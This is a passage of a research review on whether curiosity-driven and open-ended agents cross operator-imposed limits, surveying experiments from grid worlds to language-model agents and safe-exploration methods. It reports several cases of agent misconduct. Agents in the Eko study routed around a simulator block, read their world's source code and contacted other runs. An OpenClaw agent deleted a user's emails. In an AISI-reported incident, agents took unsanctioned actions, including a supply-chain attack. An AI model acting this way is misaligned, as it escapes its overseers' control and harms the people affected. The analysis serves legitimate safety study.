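Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with agents that learned their own description of the world from images. The empowerment agent now explored its whole starting room but still didn't get through the gap. The combined reward again helped, though less clearly.

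This experiment supports the general idea that the choice of intrinsic reward affects how often an agent gets into trouble, but it gives less support to the four-premise argument. The agent died because the ice attracted it, not because it sought out the lava as the last unfamiliar place. The researchers also didn't report results for an agent without any intrinsic reward, so we can't tell how many deaths curiosity added.

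None of these experiments tests a prohibition, because no agent received an instruction to stay away from anything. Lava and skulls are hazards that end an attempt or take away one of the agent's lives. Curious agents sometimes sought out risky situations and sometimes avoided them, depending on the consequences. The results don't show whether a curious agent would enter a harmless room that its operator had forbidden.

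### Does creativity cost control?

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) make a broader claim about open-ended search, which includes evolution-like methods that keep producing new designs or behaviours without a fixed goal. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, they argue that such systems involve a basic tension between creativity and control. The designer sets the incentives and surroundings but influences the results only indirectly, much as a regulator influences an economy.

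Ecoffet and colleagues say that the evidence doesn't settle whether the tension can be resolved, and their examples from biology support both sides. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that people can steer an open-ended process. But the cane toads released in Australia devastated local wildlife without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and say that open-ended AI "trades control for creativity", for two reasons. Without a fixed objective, a system is hard to steer towards valuable or safe results. And because the system and its surroundings keep changing, a restriction that works today may not work later. The second reason applies to a robot that learns to open doors. They also describe a three-way trade-off between safety, novelty and speed, in which improving any two necessarily makes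 the third worse.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and part of it follows from how the paper defines open-endedness. An open-ended system must keep producing things that are harder for an observer to predict from what the observer knew earlier. This definition requires unpredictability but not harm. For example, a robot could keep building surprising block towers in the living room indefinitely without ever opening the study door.

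Their real-world examples don't establish the trade-off either. In one, an AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after the system compressed its overfull working memory and lost an instruction to ask for confirmation first. This was a serious loss of control, but nothing suggests that a search for novelty caused it. They also cite an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw's fast-growing collection of add-on skills. Without a slower-growing collection for comparison, we can't say how much the speed of growth contributed.

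*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a curiosity reward while training language models to write text that people prefer. The reward normally applied to about 20% of the tokens, the word fragments that make up the text. On a summarisation task, raising the share to 60% made the output about 3% more varied on average. Raising it to 100% left the variety about the same as at 20%, but the score for alignment quality fell from 0.95 to 0.88. A second dataset showed a similar pattern. The score came from a model of human preferences, so it measures how well the text matched what people like. It does not measure whether the model obeyed a ban.

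The lava grid also counts against a strict trade-off, because adding empowerment to information gain made exploration safer while the agent still covered most of the grid. A trade-off like the one Sheth and colleagues describe could still apply to a system that is already as good as possible on all three measures, but most systems aren't, so a better design may improve safety and exploration together. The conflict is sharper for agents that must eventually try everything. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a negative result for such agents, but a family doesn't need its robot to try everything.

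Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a simple way to measure how much control limits discovery. A search tries to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. Comparing the result with an unrestricted search would show how many harmless discoveries the restriction prevents. For the household robot, we would measure how much less it learns about the permitted rooms when it has to stay out of the study. If it learns almost as much, the family loses almost nothing they wanted by enforcing the ban.

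## Whether language-model agents carry a curiosity drive into use

The game and grid-world agents were still learning from their rewards when researchers watched them approach skulls and lava. Many newer agents do most of their learning before they are put to use. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, makes their decisions by repeatedly reading a description of the situation, writing a command and reading the result. Developers usually fix the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. A household robot built this way receives no reward in the house, so a bonus that shrinks with each visit to the living room can't directly affect what it does. It may still explore because of habits from training or because someone asked it to.

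### Three sources of curiosity

Some robots might compute an intrinsic reward and keep learning from it in the house, in which case everything in the earlier sections would apply. What the robot explores should change as rooms become familiar, and it should explore less some time after the family switches the reward off. MAGELLAN's agent, a small language model that chose goals by estimated progress during training, shows that a language model can work this way.

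Alternatively, the manufacturer might train the robot with a curiosity bonus and then freeze its weights. If opening closed doors often earned a bonus in training, the robot may open them in the family's house too. This habit wouldn't fade as the rooms became familiar, unless training had also taught the robot to take account of places it remembers visiting. Deleting the reward code after release would change nothing, because the code no longer runs. The robot's habits may also depend on when training stopped. A novelty bonus rewards whatever is still rare, so a robot frozen late in training may seek out the things that were rare at that point.

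The simplest way to make the robot curious is to write "be curious" in its instructions. The effect should appear at once and mostly disappear when someone deletes the words, though notes the robot wrote in the meantime could preserve some of it. The request for curiosity and the ban on the study are both text, not a bonus and a penalty, so the outcome depends on how the model interprets them together. A model that follows instructions well should treat the ban as an exception to the request.

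Real systems can mix these. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent that measures its own uncertainty while it works, and calls this signal curiosity. When the agent is uncertain in an app it hasn't seen before, it looks up outside information and writes a reference card for the app. The signal operates during use, as in a robot that keeps learning, but it triggers a search for information rather than a reward.

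### What a curiosity bonus rewards in a language model

Developers often train language models on mathematics by having a program check each final answer and reward the correct ones. Models trained like this tend to settle too early on one way of answering. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, try to prevent this with a bonus for answers that the model itself finds improbable:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

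Here q is the question, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability the model assigned to each token oₜ given the tokens before it. The bonus is about 0.11 if the model assigned every token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it assigned every token 0.5.

A model could collect this bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so Dai and colleagues limit it. The total reward is

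r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB),

where r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω usually decreases during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 4 and ω is 1. An unusual correct answer can then earn up to 1.25, and an unusual wrong answer still loses at least 0.75. Dai and colleagues prove that the bonus makes the model less confident in its confident mistakes and more likely to repeat its unusual successes.

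They also tried counting similar answers. They converted each answer to a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, but most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another. Their other working bonus uses several "critics", which estimate how much reward a partly written answer will earn. The bonus is larger where their estimates differ more. With these bonuses, models scored about 3 points higher on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

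*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measures novelty differently. It compares the model's internal representations of several answers to the same prompt and gives a larger bonus to answers unlike the others.

Both methods reward variety in what the model writes. When the model is solving a mathematics problem, that variety has little to do with exploring a house, but it would be more relevant if the text were a command to a robot. In CDE, the bonus has also usually shrunk by the time training ends.

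An improbable command can be an unusual action, such as opening a door that the robot normally leaves shut. CDE's cap on the bonus would help, because the bonus could offset only a fraction of a penalty for entering the study.

### Five conditions for curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers shouldn't call CDE or most current language-model agents curious at all. One of the paper's authors is Schmidhuber, who built the first curiosity reward. The argument starts from the fixed weights. Raising the randomness of a model's output, drawing many answers or adding retrieved documents changes what goes into the model or how it is sampled, but the rule that turns text into predictions stays the same. The paper therefore says that current agents "explore stochastically", and it reserves the word "curious" for systems that meet these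 conditions:

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, as opposed to predicting its own output.
2. **Update from interaction.** Those predictions improve during the current episode because of what the agent observes.
3. **Act to learn.** The agent chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
4. **Retain the improvement.** What it learned remains available after the original observations have left its context, the text that the model can currently read.
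5. **Choose what to investigate.** The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting. This applies only to open-ended curiosity, where no person or environment supplies the question.

Suppose the robot is trying to find out what an unlabelled switch does. A robot that explores stochastically generates several possibilities, tries actions in any order and adds the results to its context. A curious robot works out which test would best distinguish between the possibilities, runs it, updates its beliefs and uses them to choose the next test.

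Amayuelas and colleagues find a different gap in each group of systems they examine. CDE fails the prediction condition because it measures surprise at the model's own text. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, retains what it learns by saving programs it has written as reusable skills. But it has no component that scores its predictions, so it can't choose actions to improve them. AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs towards a higher score, but people define the problem it works on.

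They think the first four conditions are achievable. In WorldLLM, a language model keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each observation and seeks out situations that those hypotheses predict badly, all without changes to the model's weights. No system they discuss fully meets the condition of choosing what to investigate.

The paper answers three objections. The first is that a model already learns in use, because its predictions improve as its context fills with observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can count as predicting and updating, but reply that the model doesn't choose its actions for what they will teach it, and that the improvement is lost when the text is removed from the context. The second objection is that agents with tools already interact with the world. They reply that an agent can collect observations without improving any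 prediction. The third is that reinforcement learning changes the weights. They reply that it does so between episodes of training, too late to affect what the agent investigates next.

These verdicts cover systems whose design is open to inspection. A large neural network might do something equivalent internally, so in such cases Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, and they suggest behavioural tests. To test whether an agent acts in order to learn, a tester offers it actions of similar value to the task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one, and whether that preference disappears without the intrinsic signal. This is close to the comparison needed to show that curiosity led an agent to cross an operator limit.

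The definition is too narrow to predict whether a robot will respect a limit. Its five conditions are more useful for explaining why an agent explored. A robot that only counts its visits fails the first condition because it makes no prediction about its surroundings, but its novelty bonus could still lead it into the study. An agent that fails all five conditions can also open the door because it samples an unusual command.

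### Solutions left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents follow up on unexpected discoveries. They put complete solutions into the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email and calendars, the help page listed a command that returned the solution. Each agent attempted every task ten times.

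The researchers counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent then did anything with it, such as opening the file. The ranges below cover three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it opened or used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
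| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

To check whether the agents suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the reasoning that followed each ignored solution in the runs of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7. It found no case of suspicion, and few in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. Usually the reasoning didn't mention the solution or mentioned it only in passing. The agents could use the solution when told about it. When instructed to run the solution file, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 95% of attempts.

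Telling gpt-oss-120b to be curious barely changed how often it interacted with the solution in Terminal-Bench. It did so in 29.25% of attempts with a prompt to explore before acting, and in 30.12% when the prompt also said "Be curious" and warned that the instructions might not describe the best approach. A specific instruction to investigate every file raised the rate to 37.12%. Changing the randomness of the model's sampling had a negligible effect, while longer reasoning raised the rate from 11% to 37%.

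The low rates are evidence against a strong general pull towards unexpected things, because such a pull should have shown up when following it was also useful. A high rate would have been harder to interpret, since an agent can open a solution just to finish its task. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones may notice more. The agents also had work to do, unlike a robot that the family has left alone for a few days.

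### Choosing goals without a task

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, studied what models do when they can choose their own goals. They used a game that 175 people had already played. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions to brew, then guesses which two or four ingredients it needs and in what order. After a short practice, players have 144 turns of free choice, followed by a surprise test on every recipe. People received no extra payment or course credit for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn them all was largely their own choice.

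Five models each played a text version 50 times, and the table gives averages. Goal entropy measures how evenly a player spread its choices over the six potions, from 0 for always choosing the same one to about 1.79 for choosing all of them equally often.

| Player | Goal entropy | Chose the same potion as last time | Correct during free choice | Correct on test of the six potions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
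| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept brewing it, which explains its high score during free choice and its low score on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, usually without finding its recipe. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, moved between potions more than people did but learned little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, exploring about as widely as people and learning nearly every recipe.

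Molinaro and colleagues also asked some of the models to act as the students who had taken part. GPT-5 remained just as repetitive, with a goal entropy of 0.08. So a model trained on human writing doesn't necessarily pick up human habits of exploration, and asking it to behave like a person may not produce them. However, the game reported success or failure after every attempt, which may have led the models to aim for as many correct potions as possible. Repeating a known recipe would then be sensible.

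### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave their agents no task. They put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each ran on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours. Eko could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour the program restored the island and cleared the agent's context, but Eko kept its note files. Whenever it stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

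A file called SOUL.md described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The agents climbed platforms, built towers, spelled words with cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also experimented. One noticed that a block flew higher when thrown during a jump, and guessed that the block inherited the agent's speed. It predicted that a block thrown while falling wouldn't go as high, then tested this and was right. The designers hadn't known that their simulator allowed the higher throws.

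To see how much depended on SOUL.md, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with a shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which suggests that the file's description of a curious character wasn't the main cause. But the comparison was small and doesn't show whether the agents spent as much time on each activity. The agents also still had the automatic message and a notes template for recording hypotheses and how to test them.

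The choice of model mattered more. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had SOUL.md but took up far fewer activities. Among Claude models, a language-model judge scored Opus 4.7 about five times as high for playful behaviour as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Training evidently affects how much an agent explores when nobody gives it a task, though it's unclear from these comparisons which part of training is responsible. The study contains no evidence that any of the models had received a curiosity bonus.

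The exploration was useful later. Cloos and colleagues gave the 13 experienced agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents whose notes were blank:

- Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with two of the new ones.
- The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5.
- Three experienced agents failed to throw a block onto that point from the ground, compared with more than half of the new ones.
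- The two groups built single towers of similar height.

The agents had identical weights, so their notes must have caused the difference. When the researchers erased one agent's notes on how to make extra blocks by throwing the rock, its average fell from six towers to two. Notes could also hurt performance. One agent had recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never reached a platform.

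Eko therefore meets the condition of retaining what it learns, and its throwing experiments look like acting to learn. The study didn't test whether the agents would generally prefer the more informative of two otherwise equally attractive actions. An agent that stores its interests in notes could also respond to familiarity without any change to its weights. One Eko checked its list of past drawings each hour and made a shape that wasn't on it. A household robot that kept a list of rooms it had visited might choose to enter the study for the same reason.

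### Getting round a failed action

In the eleventh hour of its run, one agent tried to place the ring around itself. The simulator blocked this because an object can't go where the agent's body already is. The agent then put the ring at the spot where the simulator returns anyone who falls off the island, walked off the edge, and reappeared inside the ring.

The agent worked around a rule of the simulator, but this was not unsanctioned exploration because no operator had forbidden it to wear the ring or leave the island. It shows that an agent may respond to a failed action by looking for another route to the same result. If a family relies on a program that stops the robot's wheels at the study door, the robot might try the garden door instead. If the family had also told the robot why the command failed, the outcome would depend on whether it followed the instruction.

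Agents in some early runs came closer to crossing an operator limit. Before Cloos and colleagues isolated the agents from the rest of the computer, some read the source code of their world or found other runs in progress and began interacting with them. Some also worked out that they were in an experiment. In the main runs, the system prompt told each agent to work only inside its own directory. The paper doesn't report whether the early agents had that instruction, so it is unclear whether they broke a rule or did something nobody had thought to forbid. The main runs couldn't test whether a curious agent would obey the instruction, because the agents were isolated.

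Cloos and colleagues warn that self-directed play can conflict with following instructions and could weaken oversight of agents. They want agents to explore in suitable places and follow instructions strictly elsewhere, with monitoring and containment during play. Their study gives a reason to take the warning seriously, but it didn't measure whether time spent playing makes an agent less obedient. An experiment could test this by giving the experienced and new agents the same ban and counting violations. The researchers' method of sorting transcripts into activities could help show what each agent was doing when it broke the ban.

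### Crossing a limit to finish a task

Agents can also cross limits with no sign of play. During a cyber test in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In October, AISI published an account of why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack. According to Cyber Daily, AISI believes a configuration error left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

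An agent with no interest in novelty would have had the same reason to look for another way to complete the task. Like a robot that enters the study to fetch a book, the agent crossed a real limit, but the assignment is enough to explain why. This holds even if the agent used unfamiliar methods, since an agent that has run out of ordinary methods has to try unusual ones.

Curiosity might still have contributed. To find out, researchers could give the same model a version of the task that has an ordinary solution. If the agent no longer crossed the operator's limits, the impossibility of the original task would be the more likely cause. If the agent solved the task and then searched unrelated systems, curiosity would become a more plausible explanation, and researchers could test it by removing any instruction or training bonus they suspected of encouraging the search.

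## Penalties, constraints and guidance tried on curious agents

Engineers can do more to restrain an agent that is still learning than one whose weights are fixed, because they can change its rewards and available actions. Some researchers have penalized curious agents for doing harm, or capped the total penalty an agent may accumulate. Developmental roboticists have more often limited what a robot can attempt at each stage of its learning, or had a person guide it. Some of these restraints stopped the agent from learning almost anything, while others helped it learn faster than it did alone.

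### A robot hand that stopped touching things

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot hand to explore without wearing itself out or breaking what it handled. They used a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers that 20 motors move through tendons, and a simulation of it. The only object within reach was a block. Sensors in the fingertips measured force, and the hand paid a penalty for sudden increases. The impact on a finger at step t is

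m = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ),

where f is the force in newtons. Building up gradually to 20 newtons therefore counts as gentler than reaching 20 newtons at once. The penalty, added up over the fingers, is

penalty = −Σ (1 − a(m)) × m, with a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2))).

Here a(m) measures how acceptable an impact is, from nearly 1 for a light touch to nearly 0 for a hard blow. The penalty is about 0.12 for an impact of 1 newton, 1 for 2 newtons, and almost 5 for 5 newtons. The penalty for light touches has to be small because a hand can't handle anything without some impact.

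The first task was to press the block with more than 5 newtons. With a reward for success and no penalty, the simulated hand learned the task quickly but struck the block hard. With the penalty added, it learned to avoid all contact. It incurred penalties for touching things before it had earned the task reward, so it never discovered that pressing the block hard enough would earn the reward.

Huang and colleagues then added curiosity to get the hand touching things again, starting with an ordinary surprise reward, given when the hand's movements had unexpected results. In a test with no task, a hand trained only on this reward had maximum impacts of 5 to 15 newtons per attempt. Adding the penalty reduced them to between 0 and 5 newtons. Both ranges exclude attempts with no impact. But with the penalty, the hand got most of its surprise reward from unusual finger positions, seldom touched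 the block, and failed to learn the pressing task.

A narrower kind of curiosity worked better. Five neural networks learned to predict the penalty itself, and the hand earned a reward when they predicted it badly. Huang and colleagues set this reward so that, whenever there was a penalty,

penalty + curiosity reward = a × surprise + (1 − a) × penalty.

In this formula, a is the acceptability of the penalty, again between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 after a light touch, so the hand gets nearly the full reward for surprise and most of the penalty cancels out. After a hard blow, a is close to 0, so the hand receives nearly the full penalty however surprising the blow was. Without this scaling, a violent movement could have brought a net reward if the networks had not predicted its penalty. A movement that touches nothing gets no curiosity reward.

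With this reward, the simulated hand learned to press the block as quickly as it had without any penalty, and with low impacts. In a second task, an impact above 3 newtons "broke" the block and ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5, while success earned 5. A hand trained only on the task reward broke the block a few times and then avoided it, so it never learned the task. Hands trained with the penalty did better, and the one that was also curious about the penalty learned fastest.

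The real hand gave similar results, although training lasted only 25,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in simulation, and each method had only three runs. With curiosity about the penalty, the hand learned to press a foam block and learned the fragile version more consistently than with the other methods. With a reward for ordinary surprise, it kept exploring its own complicated movements and struggled with the task. Huang and colleagues report success as learning curves rather than final percentages, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

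Even a hand that moved at random often struck the real block with more than 5 newtons of force, so we can't attribute all the hard blows of a surprise-driven hand to curiosity.

A penalty alone could fail in the same way for the family with the closed study. If they penalize their robot for opening the study door before it has found anything worthwhile behind other doors, it may stop opening doors altogether. It would then stay out of the study, but it would also be of little use in the kitchen.

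Curiosity about the penalty worked for the hand, but it would be a poor way to keep the household robot out of the study. The hand had to touch the block, and it could learn about hard impacts by making soft ones. The robot doesn't need to enter the study at all, and curiosity about the penalty for entering would give it a reason to go in. Huang and colleagues also allow a larger task reward to justify rougher handling when a task matters enough, whereas a family's ban applies however important the task is.

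A designer could also use a general measure of control, such as empowerment, instead of a separate penalty for each kind of harm. Mantiuk and colleagues made exploration safer by adding empowerment to information gain. Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes penalising moves that leave a robot with little empowerment, since it may be unable to recover from them. The paper describes a test in a workspace with no-go zones but gives only expected results. Such a penalty could steer a robot away from traps, but not necessarily from forbidden places, since an off-limits study full of drawers could give it more options than the hall does.

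### Wide coverage under a cost ceiling

A constrained agent keeps its costs in a separate account and has to hold the total under a ceiling. Huang and colleagues considered this approach but thought that a simpler method might be enough. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, applied it to agents that explore without any task. Their method, Constrained Entropy Maximization, looks for the policy that solves

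maximise H(ρ), subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

Here ρ is the share of time the agent spends in each state during an attempt of T steps, and H is entropy, which is largest when that time is spread evenly. The cost at step t is cₜ, and d is the limit on the expected total cost. The program estimates entropy from the distances between each visited state and its nearest neighbours, because there are too many possible states to list. Wide coverage remains the goal throughout, whereas a novelty bonus fades as the agent learns.

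The program also adjusts the weight on cost automatically. After each batch of attempts, it sets

ω ← max(0, ω + λ × (average cost − d)),

where ω is the weight and λ controls how fast it changes. If the ceiling is 25, the average cost is 45 and λ is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.2. If the average later falls to 15, the weight falls by 0.1. This avoids the difficulty in the two-room calculation, where the designer had to guess a large enough penalty in advance.

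Yang and Spaan tested the method ten times in each of five simulated environments. The simplest was a flat area with a hazard in the middle, and the hardest had a car steering among fixed hazards and moving obstacles. In another, a car drove on a hilly track, and each step it spent too far to the left counted as one violation. This resembles the ban on the study more than lava does, because only the rule made the left side off limits.

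Of the four agents compared, only Constrained Entropy Maximization ended with both wide coverage and acceptable cost. The agent that maximised coverage and ignored cost explored very widely, but it broke the cost ceiling and spent time in the forbidden areas. Two others used a similar adjustable weight to stay under the ceiling. One pursued only varied actions, while the other also earned a bonus for reaching states unlike those it had already visited. Both became so cautious that they left much of the permitted area unexplored in some environments.

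Yang and Spaan then used the trained explorers as guides for new agents whose task was to reach a goal or press the right button. Agents with the unrestricted guide quickly earned high rewards but were hardly safer than agents that started from scratch. Agents with the overcautious guide stayed safe but earned less than agents with no guide. Agents guided by the constrained explorer learned quickly and stayed within the safety limit. Part of the safety came from letting the guide take over whenever the new agent began to act unsafely. They switched this feature off for the unrestricted guide, which was unlikely to make an agent safer by taking over.

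This is good evidence that a limit need not ruin exploration, and that too much caution does measurable harm later. But the ceiling applies to an average, so a policy can meet it even if some attempts go over, and a ceiling above zero permits some violations. The agent also starts without knowing what counts toward the ceiling, so it has to enter the forbidden area to learn that it is forbidden.

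### Why agents underestimate cost

Agents trained under a cost ceiling often exceed it during training, even when a policy that respects it exists. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace much of the problem to the way agents estimate future cost. An agent over its ceiling looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost. Its estimates contain random errors, so the action that looks cheapest is often one whose cost it has underestimated:

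E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q,

where Q is the true future cost of each action and ε is an error that averages zero.

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, each with a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The robot picks the route with the lower estimate. That estimate is 12 only if both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time, and 8 otherwise. It averages 9, although neither route's estimate is biased. The robot then uses this figure to estimate the cost of earlier actions, so those estimates also tend to be too low.

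To check this, Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two standard constrained methods with the actual costs, averaged over 1,000 attempts. Both methods consistently underestimated cost in several environments. The error is most harmful where the true cost is high, because a dangerous state with a high reward can look safe enough to visit.

Their remedy reverses the idea of a novelty bonus. The agent remembers states where it incurred a cost and adds an extra "intrinsic cost" when its current state resembles them:

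intrinsic cost = √(Σ K), with K = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001).

The sum covers the ten most similar states in memory. If the current state matches all ten exactly, the result is √10, or about 3.2, before the program rescales it. If it resembles none of them, the result is close to zero. Pseudo-counts usually draw an agent towards unfamiliar states, but this one keeps the agent away from states where it has already incurred a cost. The program reduces the extra cost when it finds that the agent's estimates have become too high.

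Gao and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. It reduced violations while earning about as much reward as the other methods, or more. On the running tasks, it stayed under the ceiling throughout training. Using a fixed extra cost instead lowered the reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

A curiosity reward could make the underestimation worse, because it leads an agent to places where it has little data and its cost estimates are probably poor. These experiments used task rewards, so they did not test this. The memory also records a costly place only after the agent has been there, so it can't prevent the first entry. Gao and colleagues suggest building the memory from existing data in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive. Similarly, a family could supply pictures of the study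 before the robot begins to explore.

More recent work also aims to keep the agent within its constraints while it is still learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* guarantees this by relying on a cautious policy from the start, but it notes that a search confined to policies already known to be safe may miss the best one.

### Why a learning robot needs limits

All these methods treat a limit as something that protects people or equipment, at some possible cost to learning. Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan (2013), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Real World Sensorimotor Skills with Developmental Constraints*, argue that a robot in the real world can't learn efficiently without limits. They give three reasons:

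- **Some things can't be learned.** Others are out of reach only for now, as tennis is for a baby who can't yet grasp a racket.
- **Bodies are complicated.** With many joints and sensors, the number of possible movements grows so fast that a robot can try only a tiny fraction of them.
- **There is no end of things to learn.** A child with one book can learn to throw it into different boxes, hear how it sounds when torn or find out how it tastes. The child can then start on every other object in the house.

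Curiosity about learning progress partly solves the first problem, because a robot can stop practising an activity when it isn't improving. But the robot has to try an activity a few times to measure progress. If there are endless activities, it can't sample them all, so it needs some way to choose which to sample, which is the problem curiosity was supposed to solve. A robot can use intrinsic motivation to decide whether to continue an activity it has begun, but not to decide what it shouldn't explore at all.

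Oudeyer and colleagues therefore propose that designers confine curiosity within bounds and gradually widen them. They note that their own Playground Experiment already used such bounds. They had blocked the robot dog's back legs and given it ready-made movements for biting and striking, so it didn't have to discover how to coordinate its motors. They admit that they and others had often presented the result as a success for learning progress, although it also depended on these built-in movements.

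The argument is strongest for a robot that must learn to control its body from scratch. A robot that can already walk, grasp and recognise furniture has far fewer useless movements to rule out, so the argument is weaker there, although a house will still contain more than the robot has time to learn about.

### Releasing limits in stages

Infants don't begin with full control of their bodies. They first reach mainly with the torso and shoulder, and use the elbow more later. Their eyesight is also blurred at first. Developmental roboticists call the gradual lifting of these limits "maturation", and some have copied it in robots.

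In the version by Oudeyer and colleagues, a number called the maturational clock sets how much freedom the robot has. As the clock advances, the robot can move its joints further, send motor commands more often and choose goals farther away, but it must also get closer to a goal for the attempt to count as a success. The clock advances when the robot's overall skill has been improving and is levelling off. It stops when skill falls, which can happen when new freedom makes the robot's world harder to control. In a test with a simulated three-jointed arm, the clock slowed just after the arm could send commands more often.

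Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *The Interaction of Maturational Constraints and Intrinsic Motivations in Active Motor Development*, measured the benefit on a simulated four-legged robot. For each movement, 24 numbers set the timing and size of its leg swings. The robot chose a position and direction as its goal, tried a movement for a fixed time and recorded where it ended up. The range of possible goals was more than 25 times as large as the area it could reach.

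Baranes and Oudeyer compared versions of a learning agent. One used SAGG-RIAC, the goal-setting method that rewards progress in skill, and could choose any goal from the start. A second began with goals close to its starting position, and the circle of permitted goals widened as time passed. A third also began with a narrow range of leg movements. After 10,000 movements, they tested how close each version could get to 100 goals.

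The version with limited goals did better than the unlimited one from about the first 1,000 movements. The version with both kinds of limit did best, and its advantage over the unlimited robot was statistically significant (p = 0.0055). Without limits, the robot wasted many attempts on places it could never reach, and those attempts mostly left it near where it had started. The limits slightly reduced coverage, since the restricted robot skipped some areas that the unlimited one visited.

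Baranes and Oudeyer chose the third version's starting range of leg movements by looking at which movements a robot had used most in an earlier run, and the other versions had no such help. Some of the third version's advantage may therefore come from that extra experience rather than from releasing the limits gradually. The gain from limiting goals doesn't have this problem, although starting with nearby goals was itself a useful hint.

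By the end of every run, the limits had loosened enough to include everything the robot could reach, so maturation is very different from a ban. If a maturation clock controlled which rooms a household robot could enter, the robot would be allowed into the study once it had stopped improving in the other rooms.

### Guidance by a teacher

A robot whose limits expand outwards from easy goals can miss things it could learn. It may be able to grasp an oddly shaped cup, for instance, but never try because every similar shape is too hard. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest that a person could draw its attention to the cup. They compare the robot to people who enjoy sudoku or tennis for its own sake but would never have discovered it without seeing someone else play.

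Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration*, added a teacher to SAGG-RIAC. At regular intervals, the teacher interrupts the robot with a demonstration, and the following happens:

1. The robot records the result of the demonstration as a goal worth considering.
2. It imitates the demonstrated movement for a short while, with small variations.
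3. It returns to choosing goals by its own progress, using what it has learned from both sources.

Nguyen and colleagues used a fishing experiment to test a curious robot guided by a teacher's demonstrations. The robot acquired a wide range of skills, as curious robots tend to, and became especially good in particular areas, as taught robots tend to. The teacher was idealised, always available and never tired. To avoid favouring their method, the researchers had the teacher pick demonstrations at random from results the robot had not yet achieved. The experiment supports using demonstrations to help a curious robot learn, but it didn't test whether a teacher could keep the robot away from something.

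*Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (2018), a fuller account of the method, describes other help a teacher could give. A tennis coach, for example, can show a stroke, set up a difficult ball or ask the player to hit a certain corner. The coach can do this at fixed times, on noticing a mistake or when the player asks. Help on request is the most efficient because it arrives when the learner needs it and the teacher doesn't have to watch constantly.

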